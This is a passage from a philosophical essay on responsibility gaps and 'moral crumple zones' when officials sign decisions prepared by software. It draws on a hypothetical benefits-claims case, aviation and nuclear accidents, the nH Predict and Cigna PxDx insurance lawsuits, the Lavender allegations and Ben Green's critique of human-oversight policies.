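Matthias interprets premise 2 strictly. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making her miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may know that 97% of its lifts perform within 1% of the optimum, but Matthias thinks this does not settle who is responsible, because a statistic does not guarantee that any one lift will work. He thinks society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the responsibility gap in morals and law.

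Premise 4 comes mainly from Sparrow, who thinks a machine would need inner states as complex as a person's, and the ability to express them, before it could be responsible. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) disagree in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*. They compare a taxi driver who runs over a man lying in a dark street because stopping would cost money with a self-driving taxi that does the same for the same reason. They argue that both are indifferent to moral considerations and therefore blameworthy in the attributability sense, meaning that it is fitting to judge them badly for what they did. They add that their view can't help to close the gap if the debate is about whom to punish or who must explain. The claimant wants an explanation and perhaps a sanction, and judging the document filter badly gives him neither. Unlike the taxi, the filter also has no information about what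 a refusal does to anyone.

### What changes when a person signs

In a footnote, Matthias considered and dismissed the idea of putting a person in charge. His example is a program that detects lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. An expert could be required to check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he writes that the program exists because there is no expert, and that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have one. That was a poor guess about how people would use such software, which hospitals, employers and public agencies now give to the experts they already have. Porter, Ryan and colleagues describe keeping a human in the loop as one practical answer to responsibility gaps.

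Requiring an officer's signature considerably weakens premise 3, because nothing happens to the claimant until the officer signs, and the officer can refuse. So the original argument, which is about machines that act by themselves, doesn't apply to formal decisions.

However, the expert in Matthias's footnote checks the machine's result, and the officer may be unable to. Matthias holds that a person cannot supervise a machine that has an informational advantage over her, such as a car's navigation computer or a radar-based flight control system. The claims system has this advantage because it processed twelve documents and the officer has seen four. But unlike a pilot in fog, who cannot see what the radar detects, the officer could read the remaining documents herself. She lacks them only because someone built the screen that way, and the agency could give her the full file. If the agency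 chose not to, the people who made that decision can be asked to justify it.

### Two excuses at the same time

A responsibility gap could still exist when a person signs the decision, but only if the officer, the firm and the agency all have an excuse. The officer is excused if she could not reasonably have known that the letter was missing, and the firm is excused if it could not have foreseen that its curation policy would drop it. If the firm knew that its policy often lost specialists' letters, it is responsible even though the officer is not. If the firm had no way to know, but the officer ignored a notice on her screen that read "showing 4 of 12 documents", she is responsible.

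Responsibility sometimes passes back to whoever made the rules. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* describes a nurse who correctly follows guidelines that overlook a patient like the one in front of him. He has done nothing wrong, so responsibility falls on the people who wrote the guidelines. An officer instructed to decide on the documents shown is in a similar position. But if the firm used machine learning, nobody wrote the rule that dropped the letter. An algorithm derived it from the documents that past officers had cited. The firm's staff chose the data and the objective, but they can honestly say that they never decided anything about specialists' letters.

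A responsibility gap can arise even when everyone has been careful. In the Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!*, the philosopher Eva Schmidt describes a company with a fully automated recruitment system. The developers tested it for discrimination and found none, and a trusted independent organisation certified it. But the system is still biased against one rare combination of race and gender, and it rejects a Black woman. Schmidt thinks it would be hard to hold the developers or the company even indirectly responsible. She argues that adding a recruiter to approve each recommendation doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the recruiter wouldn't know about the hidden bias either.

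Suppose, in a similar version of the claims case, that the firm tested its policy on 2,000 past files and never saw it drop a decisive document. In this man's file, the scanning software misread the hospital's letterhead as a pharmacy advertisement, and the policy discarded the letter as junk. Nothing on the officer's screen showed that anything was missing.

The strength of the firm's excuse depends on what it needed to foresee. The test found no failures in 2,000 files, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, by the rule of thumb that after n independent trials without a failure, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n. If the agency handles 50,000 claims a year, up to about 75 letters a year could be lost. The firm could therefore foresee that some claimants might lose a benefit in this way, though not that this man would. On Matthias's view of the lifts,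 a figure like this does not make the firm responsible. But Dan, the drunk driver in Fischer and Tognazzini's case, is responsible even though he did not foresee which pedestrian he would hit. Whether gaps are common or very rare depends largely on whether foreseeing harm of this kind is enough to make the firm responsible.

### The case against the gap

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that a person is a fair candidate for punishment if she contributed to the outcome, made her own considered decision, and knew, or had a duty to know, what might happen. It rejects Matthias and Sparrow's further requirement that she have control over events after they have begun. Its example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car at that moment, but he is responsible because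 he knew the risk and chose to drive. The same applies to someone who uses a self-driving car, because the kinds of accident it can have are foreseeable.

This seems right about the driver, but the benefits officer is not much like him. The driver chose to drive and could have taken a train. The users the chapter discusses, a commander who deploys a weapon and the owner of a car, also choose the technology. The officer works with whatever system the agency buys. In the claims case, the manager who decided to buy the system is most like the driver, so the argument tends to close the gap by making the deployer responsible and leaves open whether the officer is responsible too.

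Another of the chapter's examples is closer to the signer's case. A soldier is far from the battlefield while a semi-autonomous drone searches for a terror suspect. He assesses the result and gives the order to fire, but a manufacturing error has led the drone to the wrong person. The chapter suggests that most people would consider the soldier responsible, but less so than if he had shot the man with a pistol, because the information came from the drone. The chapter's argument against the gap requires only one responsible person, and the soldier is enough. But if the signer is a little responsible because the information wasn't hers, and the designer is a little responsible because he couldn't foresee the particular error, a claimant could reasonably complain that their combined responsibility is too small for what happened to him. Gaps can perhaps be partial in this way, and finding one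 slightly responsible person does not rule that out.

Johannes Himmelreich reaches a similar conclusion by considering control. As Oimann and Tollon report his argument, a commander may not control a particular harm that an autonomous weapon causes, but he controls the risk of that harm, which is enough to make him responsible. This idea fits the claims case better than the epilepsy example does because it identifies who controls which part of the risk. The firm controls the risk through its testing and choice of objective, and the agency controls it through the cap of four documents. The officer controls some of the risk when she can open the full file, and almost none when the letter vanishes.

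Other critics doubt that the conditions in premise 1 should settle the matter. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argue that our everyday concepts of responsibility are robust enough to handle the new technology. Daniel Tigard follows the philosopher Peter Strawson, who thought that people are responsible because of our practices of holding one another responsible, rather than the other way round. Tigard argues that these practices are flexible and include more than blame. Even if the claimant cannot fairly blame anyone for the scanning error, he can still demand that the agency find out what happened and explain it.

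It is hard to say when such a practice goes wrong. Oimann and Tollon point out that if most people began to hold young children morally responsible, it would be absurd to conclude that the children were responsible. Theorists who follow Strawson usually reply that the reaction must also be fitting. But if everyone at the agency blames the officer for the letter that her system removed without a trace, their reaction is not fitting, and the natural explanation is that she could not have known about the letter. This explanation relies on the knowledge condition again, and it may be that nobody meets that condition.

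Oimann and Tollon think this general disagreement about responsibility explains why the debate has made so little progress. They found that none of the authors they examined both shares Strawson's starting point and believes in responsibility gaps. They add that the debate has mostly used two examples, autonomous weapons and autonomous vehicles, and discussed them in general terms. Neither example involves an official signing a decision based on a partial file.

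One can also accept the gap but deny that it matters much. The Cambridge chapter argues that blame serves to prevent repetition and to affirm the victim's worth, and that both are possible without a culprit. A programmer can repair the system, and a funeral honours a dead soldier whether or not anyone is to blame for his death. For the claimant, a corrected decision, the missed payments and an apology might achieve most of what blame would. But these remedies require somebody to notice the error and have the job of repairing it, and the agency may never learn that the letter existed.

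*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses a related position held by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. When a bridge collapses although everyone took reasonable precautions, society accepts that nobody is culpable. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if its makers have reduced failures as far as technically feasible and minimised the risk to each person involved. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but that what it means for AI is the question in dispute. In the claims case, at least part of the answer is clear. The firm could have put a list of the omitted documents on the screen for almost nothing. Without one, it can't claim to have made the risk as low as was feasible, however many files it tested.

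### Many hands

It is more common for several people to be partly at fault than for nobody to be at fault. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. The Cambridge chapter illustrates it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked them, and the designers had not installed a light that would have warned the captain. The hard part was working out how responsible each person was.

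The chapter treats the problem of many hands as different in kind from a responsibility gap. With many hands, some people are responsible but we have trouble identifying them or dividing the fault, whereas in a gap nobody is responsible, however much we know. To test which problem a signed decision involves, suppose investigators had a complete record of how the letter went missing. The case would be one of many hands if the record showed that a clerk had labelled the letter wrongly, a manager had set the cap at four to save time, and a data scientist had noticed poor results on old scans and said nothing. It would be a gap if everyone had taken reasonable care.

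The boundary is less sharp than this suggests, because having many people involved can give each of them an excuse. Schmidt argues, about the recruitment system, that in a complicated enough process none of the participants may be able to foresee that their contribution will combine with the others to cause harm. The clerk knows that an occasional wrong label does no damage as long as officers read whole files. The manager knows that a cap of four is safe as long as the labels are right. If neither could have known what the other was doing, both have some excuse, although their actions together led to the refusal. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accordingly treat many hands as a source of responsibility gaps that existed in large bureaucracies long before machine learning.

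The problem of many hands and a real responsibility gap need different remedies. When responsibility is spread across many people, an agency needs good records and someone with the authority to investigate. In a real gap, no investigation will find a culprit, so the claimant needs compensation that doesn't depend on fault. Matthias describes how society already does this for accidents, by spreading the cost through taxes and insurance.

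Some philosophers think that AI usually leaves several people responsible. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that it tends to produce "responsibility abundance" rather than a gap. Most versions of the claims case support him. The person deciding didn't open a file that was one click away, whoever set the quota discouraged opening it, and the firm knew its error rate, so there are three candidates for blame. The scanning error is the exception, though even there the missing list of documents counts against the firm and the agency.

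### Four things that can go missing

So far, a gap has meant that there is nobody to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this definition is too narrow and distinguish four kinds of gap.

- A culpability gap means that nobody can fairly take the blame. This is the gap that Matthias and Sparrow describe.
- A moral accountability gap means that people cannot explain to one another why they acted as they did. An example is a doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because they lie inside an opaque program. It corresponds to a lack of answerability.
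- A public accountability gap means that citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body for its decisions.
- An active responsibility gap means that the people who design, control or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unwilling to act on it.

All four kinds of responsibility gap can affect a signed decision, but some arise more easily than others. A culpability gap arises only if everyone involved has an excuse, which is unusual. A moral accountability gap arises whenever the officer cannot find out how the system chose her documents, even if the refusal was correct.

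The public accountability gap seems the most serious one for the claims case. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw on work by Stavros Zouridis and colleagues, who describe how digital systems move discretion from the officials who deal with citizens to the programmers and data analysts who translate the law into software. These people often work for private firms, which don't answer to voters and may refuse to disclose how their systems work. Virginia Eubanks reported that contractors for several US welfare systems could not or would not explain the systems' mistakes. Before the agency bought the claims system, an officer read all twelve documents and decided which ones mattered, and a tribunal could ask her why. Now much of that judgement is built into the objective the firm chose for its policy. The officer still signs the refusal, so a tribunal has no particular reason to suspect that anything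 has changed.

An active responsibility gap can develop when the firm and the agency rely on each other. The firm may not look for dropped letters because it expects officers to check the file, while the agency assumes the firm tested the selection, so nobody measures how often letters go missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish people who don't realise they have a duty from people who know it but lack the training or the strength to resist pressure. An officer who suspects that documents are missing but keeps quiet because her manager wants claims closed is in the second group.

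They also argue that a responsibility gap can arise even when the system doesn't learn. If the firm had written a simple rule to show the four most recent documents, the rule would have left out the letter whenever there were four newer ones. Anyone who read the rule could have predicted this, but the officer would have been no better able to explain the omission, and the tribunal would have been no better informed. Matthias's worry about unpredictable learning therefore explains only part of the problem with signed decisions.

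### Whose values the decision expresses

The attributability gap Zeiser describes can remain even when someone is to blame. In his example, a recruiter named Susan knows roughly how her ranking software works, but not how it weighs experience against education or how it treats a candidate's commitment to diversity. Zeiser distinguishes following such a ranking from missing an error in it. Even if the software picked the best candidate, the choice would be less hers.

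The gap is easiest to see when a system recommends an action, because any recommendation presupposes an aim, a set of acceptable means and a way of weighing side effects. Zeiser's example is a program for breast cancer treatment that predicts what past physicians would have chosen and presents the probabilities as recommendations. The program replaces the question of which treatment is right with the question of what other doctors did. A physician who uses it may agree with the result without being able to find out which values support it.

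A system that only informs leaves more of the decision to the user. If a program classifies a mole as potentially cancerous, the doctor and patient can remove it, watch it or leave it alone. But the classification reflects its makers' value judgements. Zeiser cites Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's finding that commercial programs for classifying gender made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women, largely because of unrepresentative training images. Correcting this requires a value judgement about what a fair sample of humanity looks like.

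He also argues that the way a person gathers evidence expresses her character, because it shows how sure she wants to be before she acts and how hard she tries not to disadvantage people who are already badly off. So selecting information involves value judgements, even when every item is accurate. An officer is conscientious if she would never knowingly refuse a sick man without looking for a specialist's opinion. If the system stops at four documents, it sets a lower standard of thoroughness than hers, and the refusal expresses that standard.

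Zeiser considers three remedies and finds limits in all of them. One is to let the user see the system's values so that she can endorse them, because it isn't enough for them to match hers by luck. Current explanation methods help only partly. A heat map of a scan, for example, shows which areas influenced the program's output but not whether it was reasonable to rely on them. He therefore prefers, where possible, systems that people can understand from the outset. A user who understands the system's values but rejects them is still no better off.

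Another remedy is to let the user adjust the system to her own values. This works best when she states them herself, because a system that infers her preferences from her behaviour makes it harder for her to identify the values at work. An adaptive advice policy, which predicts her reactions, has the same drawback. Adjustable values also suit some jobs badly. Two officers with different settings would treat identical claims differently, but a claimant is entitled to the law's standard of evidence whichever officer he gets. In a public agency, the values that need endorsing are the institution's, so Zeiser's ideal of a decision that expresses the individual is less attractive there than it is for a doctor or perhaps a recruiter.

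The third remedy is to use systems that only describe and to leave all value judgements to the person, but description involves value judgements too. Zeiser concludes that attributability comes in degrees but leaves open which decisions need much of it. According to *Bearing the Moral Weight*, decisions about someone's life or liberty do, because respect for human dignity requires a moral agent who owns them, even if the software is accurate and unbiased. If so, signing off on a selection without understanding it only appears to give the person affected the respect they are due.

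### Where the decision happened

Laura Crompton's *The decision-point-dilemma* (2021) starts from evidence that decision support can greatly influence users, sometimes in ways that researchers have studied little. According to Zeiser, Crompton argues that this makes it hard to identify a purely human point of decision, and she doubts that it is appropriate to blame users whose psychological biases lead them to rely too much on the system. In the claims case, the officer officially decides by signing. But almost any competent officer would have refused the claim given those four documents, and almost any would have approved it with the letter. The selection of documents settled the outcome, and no person was deciding about this claimant when it took place.

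One reply is that people have always relied on others' testimony. A minister signs a document based on a briefing, and a judge reads a summary that a clerk prepared. If a decision were ours only when nobody else had influenced it, almost no decision in an organisation would belong to anyone. Zeiser accepts that we routinely adopt other people's value judgements when we rely on scientists or witnesses, but thinks machine learning may be worse because developers make many intuitive choices that no textbook or method statement records.

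That difference looks doubtful, since a clerk who picks four documents out of twelve doesn't record her reasons either. A more important difference is that the officer can ask the clerk whether there was anything from a specialist. The clerk can reply, look again, and take some of the blame if she was careless. A supplier's document filter allows none of this unless someone has built in a way to ask. The officer also learns over the years which clerks are thorough. So the reply from testimony succeeds against the demand for a purely human decision, but it supports relying on software only where the signer has a comparable way to question the selection.

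### An act that nobody performed

Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, argues that even Zeiser's remedies miss the main problem. This is a preprint without peer review by an independent researcher, who discloses that he runs a company selling AI systems and that he used language models in drafting it, so it has no standing yet beyond its arguments. His example is a recruiter whose software ranks applicants by how likely they are to become "high performers". She can overrule it at any time, and the firm can name her as the person who decided. But nobody ever judged whether this definition of a high performer was the right standard for this job. Walton calls the result an answerability gap. Plenty of people have a connection to the decision that would justify holding them to account, but none of them exercised judgement over the standard on which it turned. (His usage is stricter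 than the ordinary sense of answerability.)

Walton departs from Zeiser here. A recruiter can be able to endorse the system's values without ever doing so, and Walton wants someone to actually make the judgement, though it need not be the person who signs. He locates this judgement at five points: the ends the system serves, the standards its outputs must meet, how people verify them, the decision to act on them, and the final form for which someone answers. If one person set the standard but another is blamed, he regards the case as closer to a problem of many hands than to a responsibility gap.

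In the claims case, the standard is that a document counts as relevant if past officers tended to cite it. Perhaps nobody at the firm or the agency ever asked whether past officers had cited the right documents. This is a plausible account of how bad standards survive, and it explains why adding another signature often achieves little.

Walton's argument is less convincing as an account of a new gap. He says someone must have considered whether the supplier's definition suits this firm and this job, so it isn't enough for the supplier to have thought carefully about the definition in general. By that test, many ordinary rules and forms have no author, including ones that work well. He accepts this, and gives the example of a support desk whose software orders requests by a measure that everyone agrees is right, although the operator never judged it for herself. Nobody there has been harmed,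 so the missing judgement can't be what makes a case blameworthy.

When harm occurs, there may be something that nobody did but that a particular person should have done. Walton himself places the main failure with those who chose the supplier and configured the system. If a manager at the agency had the job of approving the definition of relevance and approved it without asking what it measured, the claimant can fairly blame her for that.

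## The moral crumple zone

In the claims case, the officer is the easiest person to blame, whether or not she deserves it. The refusal letter carries her name, so the claimant will complain about her, and an inquiry will probably begin by asking why she refused him when his specialist had written in his support. He will probably never hear of the manager who approved the firm's definition of relevance.

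In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gives the name "moral crumple zone" to a person who takes the blame when a largely automated system fails, despite having had little control over what it did. The term comes from the part of a car that buckles in a collision to absorb the force. The analogy is deliberately inexact, because a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas in Elish's cases the human operator absorbs the damage and the technology keeps its reputation.

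### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. At about 4 a.m., two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started, but a relief valve that had opened to release pressure jammed open, and cooling water drained out. The backup water could not get through because a worker had left another valve closed after a routine test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed that valve's position. Surrounded by alarms, the operators concluded that there was too much water in the system and switched off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

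The operators controlled the pumps and made the accident much worse by switching them off, but they had no control over what they could see. No instrument showed the level of cooling water directly, so they inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout. The people who designed the control room were responsible for that. The plant's managers had known for weeks that the pipe kept clogging but chose not to shut the reactor down, and they had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but it also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish observes that people who invoke human error generally mean the operators' errors, not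 the designers'.

Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Without a reliable speed reading, the Airbus went into a mode in which its computers no longer prevented the pilots from stalling it. One of the two junior pilots pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall, and the crew never recovered. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

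Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. But Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on this model, though not yet on this aircraft. The design of the controls kept each pilot from feeling what the other was doing, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The stall warning stopped when the nose rose so steeply that the computer rejected its readings, and it sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. French investigators listed system feedback and training among the causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control".

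Certification explains much of why pilots are blamed when automation fails. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. They don't test the handover itself, although human factors researchers have found that people are bad at taking over in an emergency at the last minute. When the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has met its specification, so the failure can only be attributed to the pilot. US regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this, however much of the flying the software does.

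Operators don't always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to at least six patients. Because of a software error, its screen indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians gave another. The blame went to the manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault, and that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain.

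### How it differs from a gap and from scapegoating

In a responsibility gap, nobody is rightly to blame. A moral crumple zone is a case in which somebody takes more blame than her control over the outcome warrants. The same case can involve both. Suppose the agency reprimands the officer over the letter that the scanning software misread. If everybody took reasonable care, there was a responsibility gap, and the agency filled it by blaming a convenient person. If the firm knew that its policy often lost specialists' letters, there was no gap, and the reprimand protects the firm. The officer and the claimant may be unable to find out which happened. An agency that thinks it has found the culprit also has little reason to keep looking, so it may go on losing letters.

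Scapegoating usually happens after something goes wrong, when people who fear blame choose someone else to take it. A moral crumple zone exists beforehand, and nobody has to intend it. Elish says her term means more than a scapegoat because the structure of the system deflects the blame. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether another person in the same job would also have been blamed. If the manager blames the officer because he dislikes her, a different officer would have escaped blame. But if any officer in that job would be blamed for letters the system drops, the fault lies in how the agency designed the job.

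### From operators to signers

A pilot has to intervene in a process already under way, whereas the officer can put a file aside for a day before she signs. So a person who signs a decision generally looks more in control than an operator, and sometimes does have more control.

Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly after highly publicised accidents, when journalists need an explanation quickly. A wrong refusal rarely makes the news, and it may come to light slowly, as the Therac-25 overdoses did. But a signed refusal identifies the signer without any press coverage. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) gives two reasons why blame goes to the person nearest the harm. That person is often the easiest to sue, and their failure to intervene is the most obvious contribution to what happened. A signature records both who the person is and that they did not intervene.

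The point about certification applies almost unchanged to signers. Suppose the firm sells its system as decision support, and its contract with the agency leaves every decision to the agency's staff. A wrong refusal then can't count as a failure of the system, no matter which documents it left out, because the system was only supposed to help staff decide.

*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) describes two kinds of operator in military teams who end up as crumple zones. Some understand the situation but feel unable to affect it. Others don't understand it, because they had to decide too quickly, had learned to trust the system or had the wrong information. A signer's control and knowledge both depend largely on four features of her job, and the deployer sets most of them.

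The simplest is the time she has for each case, compared with the time a competent person would need to check the system's work.

Time doesn't help a decision-maker who can't access the full file. She needs to be able to see what the system left out, or at least that it left something out.

The officer also needs a real power to refuse. Most signers have it formally, but using it may not change the outcome. If the claim goes to a colleague who sees the same four documents and signs, the officer's refusal has protected her conscience but has not helped the claimant. A signer can also have the power to refuse but no good reason to use it. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a control room in which the alert system is so much more accurate than the operator that a rational operator would always obey it, and concludes that the operator then contributes nothing of their own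 to the outcome.

The last feature is the penalty for disagreeing with a recommendation, compared with the penalty for agreeing. The penalty can be extra work rather than a sanction. If the officer must write a paragraph of justification each time she departs from a recommendation and nothing when she follows it, every disagreement takes a few minutes that she doesn't have.

A signer who lacks any one of time, the file or real power to refuse has little control over the decision. A penalty usually makes disagreement harder but not impossible, so it tends to reduce her blame rather than remove it. An investigator can establish these things after a wrong decision only if someone kept the right records. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on emergency-response technology, recommends logging both the decision and what the operator could see when approving it. Its example of a crumple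 zone is an operator who takes the blame for approving a triage category they had no means to check.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

In the spring of 2022, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides the public health cover that older Americans are entitled to. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. In November 2023, his estate and other patients sued the insurer's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that it used a program called nH Predict instead of doctors to decide when to stop paying.

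The program belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages care after a hospital stay. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates, among other things, how many days the patient will spend in a skilled nursing facility. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* sets out the plaintiffs' side. It was published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against insurers' practices, and relies partly on reporting by STAT, the health news site that first exposed the program in 2023.

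UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account. naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, and about 122 physicians as medical directors. A coordinator can approve a patient's stay but cannot deny it. If she can't establish that the stay is medically necessary, she refers the case to a medical director, who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. The company says that only these physicians deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and don't rely on nH Predict. A spokesperson made the same point outside court, describing the tool as a guide to what care a patient may need, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

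The medical director signs the decision, but even by the company's own account, nH Predict affects the process earlier. Coordinators use it to help set the dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs to be in the facility, although the company says the final schedule is a matter of their clinical judgement. Medicare pays only while the patient needs skilled care every day, and a recovering patient will eventually stop meeting that test. An early review gives the insurer an early opportunity to stop paying. A physician can therefore assess a file honestly, without ever seeing nH Predict's estimate, and still be reviewing that file on that day because of the estimate.

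The strongest allegation concerns the coordinators. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projected days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. Suppose the target applies to a coordinator's whole caseload, and she has 50 patients with an average estimate of 20 days. That makes 1,000 projected days and a margin of ten, which a single patient who needs ten extra days would use up. Since she can't deny anything, the target can only affect whether she approves more days or sends the patient's file to a physician. If the report is accurate, naviHealth made disagreeing with the estimate a disciplinary risk for the people who choose which cases the physicians see.

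The best-known figure in the case, a 90% error rate, is weak evidence of how often denials were wrong overall. The plaintiffs derive it from the share of appealed denials that were later reversed, and they say only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody has checked the other 99,800, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The figure does show that patients who appeal usually win, which is still damaging for a process that is supposed to include an individual review by a physician.

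The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth introduced naviHealth's reviewers and software together, the increase alone doesn't show how much the software contributed.

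In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs continue with claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, because the insurer's own documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In the March 2026 order, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins told the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. She also ordered it to produce records of the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors since November 2017, which would show whether they were penalized for disagreeing with the estimate.

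After narrowing the case to a contract dispute, the judge did not require the company to disclose the program's data, rules or source code, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant. If the insurer promised that physicians would decide, it broke that promise by letting software decide, however good the software was. The lawsuit could therefore establish that the physicians' signatures meant little, even if nobody examined whether the software's estimates were sound.

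No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. On 1 September 2026, Elkins allowed the company to amend its answer (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The company had asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars lawsuits that would in effect change a rate approved by a regulator. It denies any liability in its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026). The plaintiffs must disclose their experts by 14 October. In May, the court gave them until 31 December to ask for certification as a class action and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those last two dates may have changed, since Georgetown Law lists another scheduling order from 18 September.

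The physicians in this case are not moral crumple zones in Elish's full sense, because the plaintiffs are suing the company and nobody has blamed individual doctors. But the company uses the physicians' signatures as evidence that the program decided nothing, so the physicians still protect the technology's reputation. The coordinators are closer to Elish's operators, if they did risk discipline when patients recovered more slowly than the estimate.

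### Batch denials at Cigna

The insurer Cigna used a simpler system called PxDx, which checks whether a procedure is on a list the company accepts for a given diagnosis. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong investigated it for ProPublica in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). Insurance rules in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, according to former employees, the software collected the claims that failed the check, and a doctor signed off on the denials in batches without opening any patient files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

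Cigna disputed the report, saying that PxDx is simple sorting technology that doesn't use AI, that it speeds up payment for routine, low-cost procedures, and that nobody goes without care because the reviews take place after treatment. But patients can still be denied payment, and whether the software uses AI doesn't change how carefully a doctor can read a claim in 1.2 seconds. Patients have sued over the system in federal court in California and, under a *Minute Order* (2026), have until 15 October 2026 to ask the court to certify a class.

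Of the examples here, PxDx fails the time-per-case test most completely. The doctors apparently had the authority to pull a claim from a batch, but had no information that would give them a reason to.

### Lavender

The most serious allegations of this kind concern killing. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender, which rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. According to the officers, the army approved the use of Lavender's lists after manually checking a few hundred cases and finding the system about 90% accurate. One officer said he spent around 20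 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, and added nothing but a stamp of approval.

The Israeli army denied this account, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. The officers are anonymous, and outsiders can't check either version.

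The officers said the check mostly consisted of making sure the target was a man, on the assumption that the armed groups have no women in their fighting ranks. At 90% accuracy, about 100 of every 1,000 people the system marked would be marked wrongly. Checking their sex would catch the women among them but miss every man the system had confused with a militant. If the officers' account is accurate, more time would not have helped much unless they had also looked at why the system had marked each person.

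### When human oversight protects the agency

Insurers and armies both defend these systems by saying that a human makes the final decision. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring this can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some forbid decisions made solely by machines, some insist that staff keep their discretion, and some ask for "meaningful" oversight.

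1. These policies allow an agency to use a risky algorithm on condition that a person oversees it.
2. Research suggests that people are largely unable to do this job. They often follow bad advice and overrule good advice, and explanations don't reliably help them tell the two apart.
3. So the condition doesn't provide the protection that justified allowing the algorithm.
4. It does reassure the public, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial tools.
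5. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can point to the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

In the claims case, the agency can tell critics that an officer reviews every refusal, and the firm can tell them that its software only finds documents. Both statements are true, and both make the officer seem responsible for the refusal. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI failures with older industrial disasters, describes the same pattern in medicine. If a chatbot recommends medicines that a patient should not take together, the nurse who now supervises it gets the blame for missing the mistake, while the chatbot's provider disclaims responsibility for what users do with its output.

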